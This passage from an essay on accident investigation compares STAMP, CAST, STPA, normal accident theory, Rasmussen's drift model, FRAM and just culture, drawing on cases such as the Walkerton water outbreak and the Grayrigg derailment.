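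The equipment and the program all worked as specified. More reliable valves would not have helped, and a backup computer running the same program would have frozen the controls too. The design lacked a rule relating the flow of catalyst to the flow of water. Leveson's rule is that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the program must open the water valve first. This is a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard. Her version is slightly too weak, because some water was already flowing when the controls froze. The constraint needs to require enough water to cool the reaction, even during an alarm.

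An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on what it is connected to and what else is happening. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as happens on a ferry. When the ferries docked, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

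One could also describe the reactor accident as a failure by whoever wrote the instruction to freeze the controls, and Reason might have called that instruction a latent condition. But freezing everything and calling for help sounds cautious, and someone checking the design for parts that could break would have had little reason to question it. They would have been more likely to notice the problem if they had asked what had to be true of the catalyst and the water at every moment.

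### One control loop

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) breaks a loop into a few parts, which the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander can illustrate.

The controller is whoever or whatever makes the decisions, in this case the landing software. The controlled process is what the controller acts on, here the spacecraft's descent. The controller acts through commands, called control actions, such as the one to shut down the descent engines. Feedback is the information the controller gets back, here from sensors on the landing legs.

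The controller uses feedback and other information to form a process model, its picture of the current state of the process. A person's process model is a set of beliefs. A program's is stored data, such as whether the spacecraft has landed. The controller also has a control algorithm, the rule for choosing a command given the process model. The lander's rule was to shut down its engines as soon as it landed, because running them on the ground would damage it.

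When the legs unfolded, the sensors sent a false signal. The program recorded a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The rule was sensible and the engines obeyed the command, but the process model was wrong. Leveson and Thomas write that such false signals were expected but that the software requirements did not cover them. This may have been because nobody meant the program to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor.

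People's process models go wrong in similar ways. A control-room display may show that a valve has moved when the sensor has detected only that power reached the valve. Feedback may also arrive too late, or not at all. Leveson borrows the principle from systems theory that no control system performs better than the channel that supplies its measurements.

Many processes have several controllers, and each may rely on another to check something. In 1999 the US Air Force lost a Milstar communications satellite after an engineer typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 into a file of constants for the rocket's flight. Leveson recounts that nobody tested the file used for the flight, and that everyone assumed somebody else had. A second engineer compared two printouts in different number formats and missed the error. Quality assurance staff checked only that the form had all the right signatures.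 Two groups ran simulations with other values because they wrongly thought they could not use the real ones.

The French psychologist Jacques Leplat found a similar pattern in the steel industry, where 67 per cent of incidents with material damage happened in areas where different groups worked on the same thing. Those areas made up only a small part of the whole.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

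*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists the ways a command can lead to a hazard. The reactor can illustrate all of them.

| How the command is unsafe | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The computer adds catalyst and never turns on the cooling water |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | The computer adds catalyst while the condenser is out of order |
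| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer adds catalyst first and water afterwards |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | The computer turns the water off while the reaction is still producing heat |

The entries overlap. The lander's command to shut down its engines was both harmful in that situation and too early. The overlap matters little because the list is meant to prompt questions, and nobody needs to count the accidents under each heading. A controller can also give a safe command that the equipment does not carry out, for example because a valve sticks, so an analyst has to check for that separately.

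The same loop applies to organisations. A government passes laws that constrain regulators, regulators set rules and inspect companies, managers write procedures and allocate money, and operators run the equipment. Each level needs feedback from the one below, such as inspection reports, test results and complaints. These people, organisations and machines form the control structure. A regulator's process model is what its staff believe about the companies they regulate, and it may be wrong, as the lander's record of having landed was.

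### The two procedures

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for investigating a past accident. In Leveson's account, the analyst lists the events closest to the loss, then identifies the hazard and the safety constraints that should have prevented it. The analyst next draws the control structure meant to enforce those constraints and works out what happened in the physical equipment, then moves up the structure through the operators, managers, regulators and government.

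At each level, he records which constraint the controller was responsible for, what the controller did, what feedback it had, what it believed, and what pressures it was under. He then looks at the structure as a whole, including how the controllers coordinated and how the structure changed over the years. He makes recommendations only at the end.

CAST can be used even when the process at the bottom of the control structure is not a machine. MIT's list of recent studies includes one that uses it to examine suicide and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of an aircraft carrier.

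STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same ideas before an accident. The manual for Astah, a program for drawing such models, gives four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. A loss scenario is an account of how an unsafe command could arise. For the reactor, an analyst might identify too little cooling water during the reaction as hazardous and then look for anything that could keep the flow low, which should include the rule about freezing the controls.

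Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons with older methods of hazard analysis, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They say that in some of these comparisons there had been a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. That would be impressive evidence, but they give no figures and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. A longer list of scenarios is also useful only if the additional ones are plausible, and dealing with them costs money.

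Neither procedure gives the probability of an accident. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that probabilities suit only stochastic events, which follow a statistical pattern even though nobody can predict them individually. They say the behavior of software and people is not stochastic. This is mostly right about software, because a program in the same state with the same inputs will normally do the same thing every time. But the situations in which a program runs vary, and an engineer could estimate how often a gearbox runs low on oil just after the computer adds catalyst. People's slips seem to fit the definition of stochastic quite well.

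Leveson and Thomas are more convincing about how badly such estimates can go wrong. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Even so, a manager who can afford only two of twenty recommended changes needs some idea of how much each would reduce the risk, and STPA does not provide that.

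### Walkerton: the operators

In May 2000, bacteria contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in southern Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, set out what happened in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002). Leveson used the inquiry's findings for a STAMP analysis.

The town drew its water from three wells. Well 5 was only a few metres deep, in fractured rock that let surface water reach it quickly. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 millimetres of rain fell and washed bacteria, including a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, from manure on a nearby farm into the well. The farmer had followed accepted practice.

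The town's utilities commission ran the water system, with Stan Koebel as general manager and his brother Frank as foreman. On 13 and 14 May, Frank Koebel made the daily check of Well 5 without measuring the chlorine residual, the amount of chlorine left in the water after treatment. If the residual disappears, contamination is using up the chlorine faster than the equipment adds it. He entered made-up figures on the daily sheet, as the utility's employees had done on most days for more than 20 years.

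On 17 May, a laboratory told Stan Koebel that samples of the town's water contained *E. coli*. When the local health unit called two days later about sick children, he said he thought the water was "okay". He was hiding that he had run Well 7 for days without a chlorinator, although Well 7 turned out not to be the source of the contamination. The health unit did not tell residents to boil their water until 21 May.

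These events form a short, accurate chain. At the inquiry, the provincial government argued that Stan Koebel or the utility was solely responsible and that nobody else could have prevented the outbreak. O'Connor called this argument "simply wrong", although he found no excuse for the false records or Koebel's silence.

In STAMP's terms, the operators' constraint was to add enough chlorine to kill bacteria and to check this by measuring the residual. They added too little, but according to O'Connor the contamination was probably heavy enough to overwhelm even the normally correct dose. The missing measurement therefore mattered more than the low dose, because protecting the town required someone to notice that the residual had gone and shut off the well.

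The operators mistakenly believed that the untreated water was safe, and they often drank it at the wells. Stan Koebel did not know that *E. coli* could kill. Measuring chlorine looks like paperwork to people who believe the water is clean, and the operators had stopped collecting the feedback that might have changed their minds. They did hear from residents who disliked the taste of chlorine and wanted less of it.

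The Koebels were certified as operators on the basis of experience, without taking a course or an examination. The elected commissioners who oversaw the utility paid attention mainly to its finances and relied on Stan Koebel, the manager, for everything to do with water safety. He was also their only regular source of feedback about his own work. In 1998 they received an inspection report describing serious problems, and they accepted his word that he would correct them. Leveson writes that they asked him for an explanation, but O'Connor found that they did not.

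### The laboratory and the health unit

The laboratory that found the *E. coli*, A&L Canada Laboratories, had only just taken over Walkerton's tests. Its constraint was to make sure that a bad result reached someone who could warn the public. Under provincial guidelines, laboratories were supposed to report such results to the Ministry of the Environment, which was then supposed to tell the local medical officer of health. A&L did not know about the guidelines. According to Leveson, it thought results were confidential and should go only to its client, Stan Koebel. The ministry had no way to tell private laboratories about the guidelines, and so could not learn that A&L had not heard of them.

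Reporting through the ministry was already unreliable. Between January and April 2000, the town's previous laboratory told the ministry five times that it had found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting in. Each time, the ministry phoned the utility, heard that it was fixing the problem, and did not tell the medical officer of health.

The health unit's constraint was to warn people when their water might be unsafe. The ministry had promised to pass on all bad results, so when none arrived, the unit's staff believed there were none. They also believed what Stan Koebel told them.

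Leveson's chart of the health unit's role lists "Advisory delayed" as an inadequate control action. O'Connor examined the same two days, 19 and 20 May, and concluded that the unit should not be faulted for the delay. Its staff had asked Koebel about the water twice each day. *E. coli* usually spreads through food, people outside Walkerton were ill too, and the unit knew of no North American outbreak traced to a treated water supply. An unnecessary warning would also have done harm, including making people less likely to believe the next one. O'Connor commended the residents who had begun boiling water or buying bottled water by 19 May, but he cautioned against using hindsight to judge the professionals.

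CAST does not protect an analyst from hindsight, because "inadequate" often just means that an action was followed by harm. Leveson's text is fairer than the chart, since it gives several of the same reasons for the delay. O'Connor did criticise how the unit publicised its warning. The unit used local AM and FM radio but not television or leaflets, and Leveson reports that only about half the residents heard about the warning that day.

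### The ministry and the provincial government

The Ministry of the Environment's constraint was to ensure that water systems had treatment and monitoring suited to their risks. It had recognised from the start that Well 5 was vulnerable to surface water, but in 1979 it approved the well without special conditions. In 1994, it changed its guidelines to call for continuous monitors at wells of this kind. These monitors measure the water's chlorine residual and cloudiness, and can sound an alarm or shut off the well. The ministry did not review existing wells to see which needed monitors, and the Koebels lacked the training to work it out themselves.

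Ministry inspectors visited Walkerton in 1991, 1995 and 1998. They treated Well 5 as a secure source because nobody had told them to look up its history, which was in the ministry's files. They also had no instructions to review the operators' daily sheets, and O'Connor concluded that examining them properly would have exposed the false readings. The ministry therefore lacked feedback about both the well and the people running it.

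Its staff did know from the 1998 inspection that *E. coli* was turning up more often in treated water and that chlorine levels were too low. They believed the utility's assurances that it would improve, as they had believed earlier ones. More than two years later, they had not scheduled another inspection. Like Stan Koebel, several officers in the local office did not know that *E. coli* could be lethal.

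The provincial government, at the top of the control structure, had to give its regulators enough resources and find out whether its own changes made the water less safe. By 1998–99, it had cut the ministry's budget by more than $200 million and its staff by over 30 per cent. Senior officials and ministers had received warnings that the cuts could endanger health, but they considered the risks manageable and went ahead without assessing them.

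As part of the cuts, government laboratories stopped testing water for municipalities in 1996, and most towns turned to private ones. The rule about reporting bad results remained a guideline. This had been acceptable while the government did the testing, but private laboratories had no legal obligation to follow the guideline or even to know about it. Leplat called this kind of mismatch asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not.

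The government had no programme to check whether the reporting still worked. In 1997 the health minister asked the environment minister to change the law or give assurances that the proper authorities would hear about bad results. The environment minister replied that the guideline dealt with the matter, and the government's campaign against red tape discouraged anyone from pressing for a regulation.

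### What each account recommends

An investigator who considered only the Koebels would probably have recommended dismissing them and ordering their successors to measure chlorine every day. Leveson's analysis also points to changes at every level above them. O'Connor estimated how much difference some of these changes would have made in May 2000.

| Change | Likely effect on the outbreak, according to O'Connor |
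|---|---|
| Operators measure chlorine at Well 5 every day | A much smaller outbreak, but not none |
| Stan Koebel tells the health unit the truth on 19 May | 300 to 400 fewer illnesses |
| Commissioners follow up the 1998 inspection report | Possibly a smaller outbreak |
| The province requires laboratories to report bad results directly to health officials | At least 300 to 400 fewer illnesses, but probably no fewer deaths |
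| The ministry requires continuous monitors at Well 5 | No outbreak |

The most effective measure is a chlorine monitor at the well, close to the end of the chain. But an investigator who looked only at the operators would have had little reason to recommend one, because their misconduct did not cause the lack of monitors. Even an honest and careful operator who measured chlorine once a day would have let contaminated water into the pipes between visits. The ministry should have required the monitors, and it would have had to check its old approvals to learn that Well 5 needed them.

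This does not show that an investigator needs STAMP to find such causes. O'Connor didn't use it, and Leveson took most of her facts from his inquiry. In 2004 Leveson wrote that her models of several accidents, apparently including this one, were more complete than the official reports. But completeness has a drawback. She counts the lack of legal controls on land use around Well 5 as a weakness, citing a 1978 meeting where ministry representatives suggested them. O'Connor considered the same meeting and pointed out that it was mainly about a different farm from the one the bacteria came from.

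O'Connor judged each deficiency by whether correcting it would have prevented the outbreak, made it smaller or made it less likely. Leveson's charts put the deficiencies side by side without sorting them this way. An analyst using CAST would benefit from applying O'Connor's test, although the test requires evidence about bacteria, dates and doses that no diagram of the control structure contains.

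The analyst also has to decide where the structure ends. Leveson's goes up to the provincial government, with federal guidelines above it. She could have extended it to the voters who elected a government committed to cutting spending, or sideways to the livestock industry. Drawing the structure does not settle where to stop, but readers can see what the analyst included and argue about what is missing, whereas the five whys leaves no record of the discarded answers.

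After the outbreak, Ontario changed several levels of the structure. The Walkerton Inquiry's chapter on the ministry makes recommendations on training operators and making information accessible. The second part of the inquiry recommended protecting water sources and setting standards for treatment and monitoring. BTW Media reports that the Safe Drinking Water Act of 2002 replaced reliance on guidelines with legal duties, including a duty to report bad test results. The Koebels were also prosecuted and sentenced for common nuisance.

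An analysis on this scale is expensive. O'Connor held nine months of hearings and heard 114 witnesses, including the Premier and two former environment ministers. Leveson and Thomas's claim that their approach costs less applies to STPA and hazard analysis, not to finding out what a cabinet knew. If the Walkerton utility had investigated the outbreak itself, CAST would have given it a good list of questions but no power to make the ministry or the Premier answer them.

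## Drift, tight coupling and how the models compare

Continuous monitors would have prevented the Walkerton outbreak, and the ministry's guidelines already called for them. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was interested in accidents for which nobody could have specified such a fix in advance. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have such an accident however hard people try to prevent it, because their parts can fail together in ways no designer foresaw.

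### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow explains the two variables of his theory in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry. The first is how the parts of a system interact. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle stops the line, and everyone can see why. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can cause trouble somewhere unexpected. Perrow calls the assembly line's interactions linear and the chemical plant's complex.

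The second variable is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes can't wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take an absent teacher's class. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures can confuse its operators and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls this a normal accident because it is built into the system, even if it is rare.

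Perrow's main example is Three Mile Island, where four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together they produced indications that were correct yet misleading. Afterwards the industry retrained its operators and modified the design. Perrow called these measures "useful, if minor, steps" in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. He thought society should abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled.

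This advice depends on being able to identify the dangerous systems in advance. Perrow's chart puts nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the corner for complex, tightly coupled systems. Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all happened in the years after his book. He classed none of them as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. Three of the four involved systems from that corner of the chart, so a system's place there does not show what kind of accident to expect.

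Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the perspective apparently can't be falsified. A long safe record can't refute the theory, because a normal accident may still happen tomorrow. An analyst can also change whether a given accident counts as normal by changing where the system's boundary is drawn. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory's concepts are badly defined and that it covers very few accidents.

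Few people have tried to test normal accident theory. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. He suggested that tight budgets can create tight coupling, which may be true. But the finding supports the theory less strongly than "validated" implies, because almost any theory of accidents would predict that resources matter. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which analysed a sample of the same size and period, found the relationship while controlling for complexity and coupling, which suggests that resources matter for other reasons too.

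A fairer test would have engineers rate many systems for complexity and coupling before anyone looked at the accident records. The order matters because, as Perrow writes, investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas in 1985. Afterwards, they called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

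### Drift towards the limit

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described how a system that starts out safe can become dangerous. He pictured work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes broke, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third, people lose control of the hazard. Managers push work away from the first boundary by asking for efficiency, and staff move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push practice towards the third. People try small variations all the time, most of which do no harm, and the ones that save money or effort tend to stay.

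In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The immediate errors were that the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep and nobody checked them. Rasmussen's chart of the accident also includes equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, time pressure, and the ship's transfer to a port with a different berth from the one at Calais. People in separate departments and companies were each trying to do their own job cheaply, and none of them could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used up.

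Rasmussen concluded from cases like this that when many people have prepared the way for an accident, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can set it off. If a new safety measure had prevented that act, another would very likely have set off the accident on another day. This is the broadest argument against remedies that target the last act before an accident, but it applies only where the safety margin has gone.

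Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap, a chart that shows who helped make an accident possible. It has six levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and associations, then two levels of planning and management. Below those come the physical events and people's actions, and at the bottom the equipment and surroundings. Arrows connect decisions to their consequences. In one example, a lorry carrying dangerous goods leaves a narrow, snowy road and its tank spills into a reservoir. The arrows connect the accident to the driver's choice of route and, higher up, to the transport schedule, road maintenance and the national budget for roads.

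The limit is hard to see before someone crosses it, and having several barriers makes it harder. Nothing visible happens when one of them lapses, so the saving seems to carry no risk. Each person's limit also depends on which barriers other people have let lapse.

Rasmussen considered three responses. Designers can widen the safety margin, but people tend to use up the extra room, as he thought drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Managers can run safety campaigns, which counter the pressure for efficiency for as long as they last. He preferred the third response, which is to identify the limits, make them visible to workers, and let workers practise operating near them.

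The *Herald*'s captain could not see the bow doors from the bridge. Captains in the company had asked for indicator lights, and management had dismissed the idea. The lights would have made one limit visible at very little cost. They would not have shown how the extra weight had affected the ship's stability, which somebody would have had to calculate from information held by several departments.

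The evidence that organisations drift comes mostly from accident histories, which leave out companies that cut the same corners and then stopped. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift under pressure for better performance. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but showing how common it is would require measurements from real workplaces.

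### Ordinary variation

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, went further than Rasmussen in treating accidents as a product of normal work. His Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) dates from 2004, according to *Guidance on FRAM* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* begins with the idea that things go right and wrong in basically the same way. Staff constantly adjust to missing information, late colleagues and shortages, and these adjustments are usually why the work gets done. Sometimes several adjustments reinforce one another and cause an accident.

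An analyst using FRAM divides a job into functions and records six things about each: its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control. The output of one function may be a resource for another. In a Dutch hospital's model, for example, seeing a surgical patient in the clinic relies on looking at the patient's file. If the file gives an old dose of a blood-thinning drug, the appointment can go as usual and still produce a dangerous plan. Analysts often draw one model from the written protocol and another from interviews about what people do, then compare them.

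According to *Introduction to FRAM*, an analysis should lead to recommendations for damping unwanted variation. In *Enhancing team process improvement*, Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) tried this on nine wards in eight Dutch hospitals. They interviewed 63 staff about checking patients' medicines before discharge and showed the wards where practice differed from protocol. Eight wards then listed twelve changes in total, three of which they had put into effect.

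One of the three was a simple, specific remedy for nurses who had been phoning the pharmacy about deliveries because they did not know the answer was in the patient's file. The ward told them to look there. Two of the other nine were reminders to physicians, and none of the twelve made an error impossible. A FRAM analysis can therefore end in the same weak actions as a root cause analysis, but it does make it easier to think of changing the protocol when staff have found a better way of working.

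*Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* (Luijcks, Visser and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at two Dutch university hospitals found FRAM diagrams confusing. When the researchers replaced the hexagons with something more like a flowchart, running from left to right, the clinicians made plenty of suggestions. The hospitals tried two of them for six weeks: a meeting about each patient's medicines a week before surgery, and an earlier phone call from the pharmacy to check what the patient was taking. The clinicians' preference for a flowchart is a little awkward for FRAM, which was built to replace linear thinking.

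FRAM may be more useful for explaining why an existing barrier is weak. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* cites a hospital study in which time pressure, interruptions and a mismatch of resources led staff to skip double checks of medicines or do them superficially. An investigator who knew this would hesitate to recommend another double check.

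### Three methods and one derailment

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. It had run over a set of points, the movable rails that send a train from one track to another. Metal stretcher bars should have held the moving rails the right distance apart, but all of them had failed. The local track manager had volunteered to inspect the points five days earlier, combining this with an inspection of his own because track access was limited and there were too few staff. He forgot to inspect the points. Nobody at a meeting the next day noticed the omission, and the inspection was recorded as done.

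Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed this accident using AcciMap, STAMP and a method that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had adapted from the Swiss cheese model for its own investigations. All three analyses linked the forgotten inspection to how Network Rail, the company in charge of the track, managed maintenance.

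| Method | What it brought out | What it missed or obscured |
|---|---|---|
| ATSB's Swiss cheese method | Many weak risk controls, with Network Rail's approach to maintenance behind a number of them | Feedback that managers lacked, and the circumstances in which they made decisions |
| AcciMap | How management decisions, such as the rules on access to the track, affected work lower down | Feedback that managers lacked, and any influence of government |
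| STAMP | Who was responsible for each safety constraint, and what information and feedback they had | A picture of the whole accident that outsiders could easily follow |

Some of the gaps came from the evidence, not the method. Underwood and Waterson worked only from the official report, which contained no information for AcciMap's top level. It also included too little history for them to determine with STAMP whether years of reorganisation at Network Rail had made an accident more likely. They therefore could not tell, even after the accident, whether practice there had drifted towards the limit.

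STAMP took about twice as long as either of the others. Underwood and Waterson concluded that it expressed systems theory most clearly, but that the Swiss cheese model remained a viable basis for investigation if people used it with a proper method. Their results support this conclusion, which counts against the claim that Reason's model is just a row of dominoes. But they left out the last step of CAST, writing recommendations, which is a large gap because they could not say whether a railway that used STAMP would have fixed anything different.

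### Would another analyst agree?

Underwood and Waterson rated the reliability of STAMP and the ATSB's method as moderate and that of AcciMap as low. They based these ratings on how much guidance each method gives its users, and acknowledged that the ratings were subjective without formal tests. One researcher applied each method, and the other then reviewed the result. A proper test of reliability would require several analysts to work independently from the same evidence.

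Researchers have tested whether analysts agree more often with HFACS, because its fixed categories make agreement easy to count. Its developers have reported good agreement between coders. Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) had military air traffic controllers classify incidents with an Australian version and found that they agreed too rarely for the classification to be reliable. STAMP and AcciMap have no fixed categories, so two analysts may disagree about what counts as a factor before they even consider its cause.

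Demonstrations by experts are little help here. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson applied her own procedure to a Dutch chemical accident for a European benchmarking exercise in 2016 and 2017. An analysis by a method's inventor shows the method at its best, which may be much better than what a safety officer would produce after a two-day course.

Researchers have also tested STPA, the version of STAMP for finding hazards beforehand. The usual alternatives are fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component might fail. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply all three to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more software safety requirements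 than the other two but took these beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from the two.

These are small studies, one of students and one of a single system. They give some support to Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more, but none to their claim that it costs much less.

### Why investigators keep the simpler tools

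The Swiss cheese model is still the most widely used in practice, even though researchers have favoured systemic methods for years. In *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, Underwood (2013) interviewed 42 safety professionals to find out why, and traced the gap to many factors that affect whether people hear about these methods, adopt them and keep using them.

Investigators still use the Swiss cheese model instead of STAMP or AcciMap partly for practical reasons. Companies and lawyers want an explanation quickly, and a lesson that arrives too late is no use. Investigators who track trends also need standard categories, which STAMP and AcciMap lack. Underwood and Waterson add that people tend to choose a method that suits how they already think, and that a consultant may not want to try something unfamiliar in front of a client. The Swiss cheese picture is also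 easy to remember and explain to a board.

Underwood then had six trainee accident investigators use STAMP on evidence they had collected in a simulated investigation. They found it too hard to use, and its diagrams did not meet their needs. Six trainees are too few to represent the profession, but people who had chosen accident investigation as a career should have been receptive to the method. He recommended adapting the systemic methods to investigators' needs and using them alongside other methods.

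The investigators' preference for the simpler method seems reasonable up to a point. At Grayrigg it found the same weakness in maintenance in half the time, and a team could spend the hours saved on more interviews. But the method would be a poor choice for an accident like the one at the English chemical reactor, where every component worked.

### Does systemic investigation prevent repeats?

Nobody appears to have shown that organisations that use systemic models to investigate accidents have fewer repeat accidents. The comparisons above measured what analysts found, how long they took and whether they liked the method. More complete findings ought to lead to better remedies, but the New York hospital and many others went wrong when turning findings into remedies, and a better diagram does not solve that problem.

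The Dutch researchers had planned to measure FRAM's effect on safety. *Can using the functional resonance analysis method, as an intervention, improve patient safety in hospitals?* (van Dijk, Meulman and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which wards would start using FRAM at different times, in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the wards had to join whenever they could spare the time, so the researchers gave up the random order. They did not determine whether safety had improved.

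England's health service made a much larger change in 2022, when it published its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. The framework ended the expectation that hospitals would carry out a root cause analysis of every serious incident. Hospitals can now choose which incidents to study in depth and are encouraged to use systems-based methods. Counting incidents before and after will not show whether this worked, because the service replaced its national reporting system at about the same time and hospitals no longer classify incidents in the old way. Comparing early and late adopters is unlikely to help much either, because most hospitals switched within about a year of each other, which leaves very little time to detect a fall in rare events such as wrong-site operations.

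## Whether a systemic explanation leaves anyone responsible

Critics of systemic explanation object that if the system explains the accident, nobody is held responsible for it. A family that reads one of the English health service's newer, systems-based reports may learn a lot about staffing and equipment without finding out whether anybody did wrong. Relatives who wanted someone to admit fault get a description of the system instead. A careless surgeon goes back to work, and his colleagues learn that carelessness has no consequences. Managers escape responsibility too, since their decisions also have causes. For example, the manager who cut the supervisor's post at Bhopal was responding to falling sales. Taken far enough, this reasoning excuses everybody, and a chief executive can blame the system even though he was running it.

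Some safety researchers share part of this view. In 2009 Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, who had led the infection study in Michigan, argued that hospitals needed to balance "no blame" with accountability. Once a hospital has made it easy for staff to clean their hands and taught them why it matters, they wrote, a doctor who habitually doesn't do it is choosing not to. They suggested barring such a doctor from treating patients for a week.

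### Cause, sanction and prevention

The question of who is responsible for an accident can mean who caused it, who deserves punishment, or who is in a position to prevent the next one. These questions often have different answers. The worker who washed the pipes at Bhopal may have helped cause the disaster, but inserting the slip blind was not his job. A manufacturer can redesign a confusing package without having done anything that deserves punishment. A drunk driver who gets home safely deserves punishment even though he caused no harm.

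The objection assumes that explaining an act excuses it, which is often untrue. A court can accept that a driver was speeding because his employer set an impossible schedule, fine him anyway, and penalize the employer as well. But an explanation can also show that punishing someone would be unfair, as with the helicopter pilots over Iraq, who broke the radio rule because their commander had exempted them from it.

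One inquiry can't easily answer all three questions, because people speak less freely to an investigator who may punish them. The National Patient Safety Foundation therefore leaves blameworthy acts to a separate process. It also forbids hospitals to use the safety team's findings for discipline.

### Just culture

Somebody still has to decide which acts are blameworthy. Reason used the term "just culture" for an organisation where people trust that they can report errors safely but know which acts will be punished. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* he set out a series of tests for distinguishing blameworthy acts from blameless ones.

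The first tests are whether the person intended the harm, which would make it sabotage, and whether drink or drugs were involved. The next is whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule and, if so, whether the rule was available, intelligible, workable and correct. If the person did not knowingly break a rule, the substitution test applies, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors. The test is to imagine a colleague with similar training and experience in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew, and to judge whether the colleague would have acted differently. Blame is inappropriate if the colleague would have done the same, and even if not, poor training or inexperience may still explain what the person did.

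Three invented cases from a hospital ward show how the tests work.

| Act | What the tests bring out | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: a nurse reaches for one drug and picks up another in an almost identical box | A careful colleague could easily do the same | No sanction; store the drugs apart or change supplier |
| Routine shortcut: a nurse scans a spare copy of a patient's barcode because the wristbands smudge | She knowingly broke a rule, but it was barely workable | Buy better wristbands, then expect staff to use them |
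| Recklessness: a nurse silences a patient's heart monitor so that he can sleep | He knowingly broke a workable rule and could see the danger | Discipline, and a check on why nobody noticed |

David Marx, whose version of just culture many American hospitals use, recommends consoling someone who slips, coaching someone who takes a risk, and punishing someone who is reckless.

Taken literally, the substitution test is too harsh on slips. If nurses pick up the wrong box once in a thousand attempts, another nurse would almost certainly have picked up the right one. A fairer test is whether a competent colleague could readily have made the same error. Before the Ladbroke Grove crash, other drivers had repeatedly passed signal SN109 at red, so the railway already had evidence that a competent driver could.

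For shortcuts, the test can be too lenient, because it measures what is common rather than what is acceptable. Walkerton's operators, who had falsified chlorine readings for decades, would have passed if the imagined colleague came from the same utility. Investigators should therefore choose some of the comparison group from elsewhere. They should also describe the situation to the group without revealing the outcome, to guard against hindsight bias. Courts are also prone to this bias and, as Hopkins points out, often conclude after an accident that a reasonable person would have behaved differently.

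### A few doctors, many complaints

The substitution test can also clear a person too easily if investigators apply it to one event at a time. A surgeon may make five times as many errors as his colleagues, even if each error is one that any of them could have made.

Marie Bismark and colleagues (2013) examined nearly 19,000 formal patient complaints about Australian doctors over about a decade. Three per cent of the country's doctors accounted for 49 per cent of the complaints, and one per cent accounted for a quarter. In the United States, David Studdert and colleagues (2016) studied 66,426 malpractice claims paid between 2005 and 2014. About one per cent of all doctors had two or more of these claims and accounted for 32 per cent of them.

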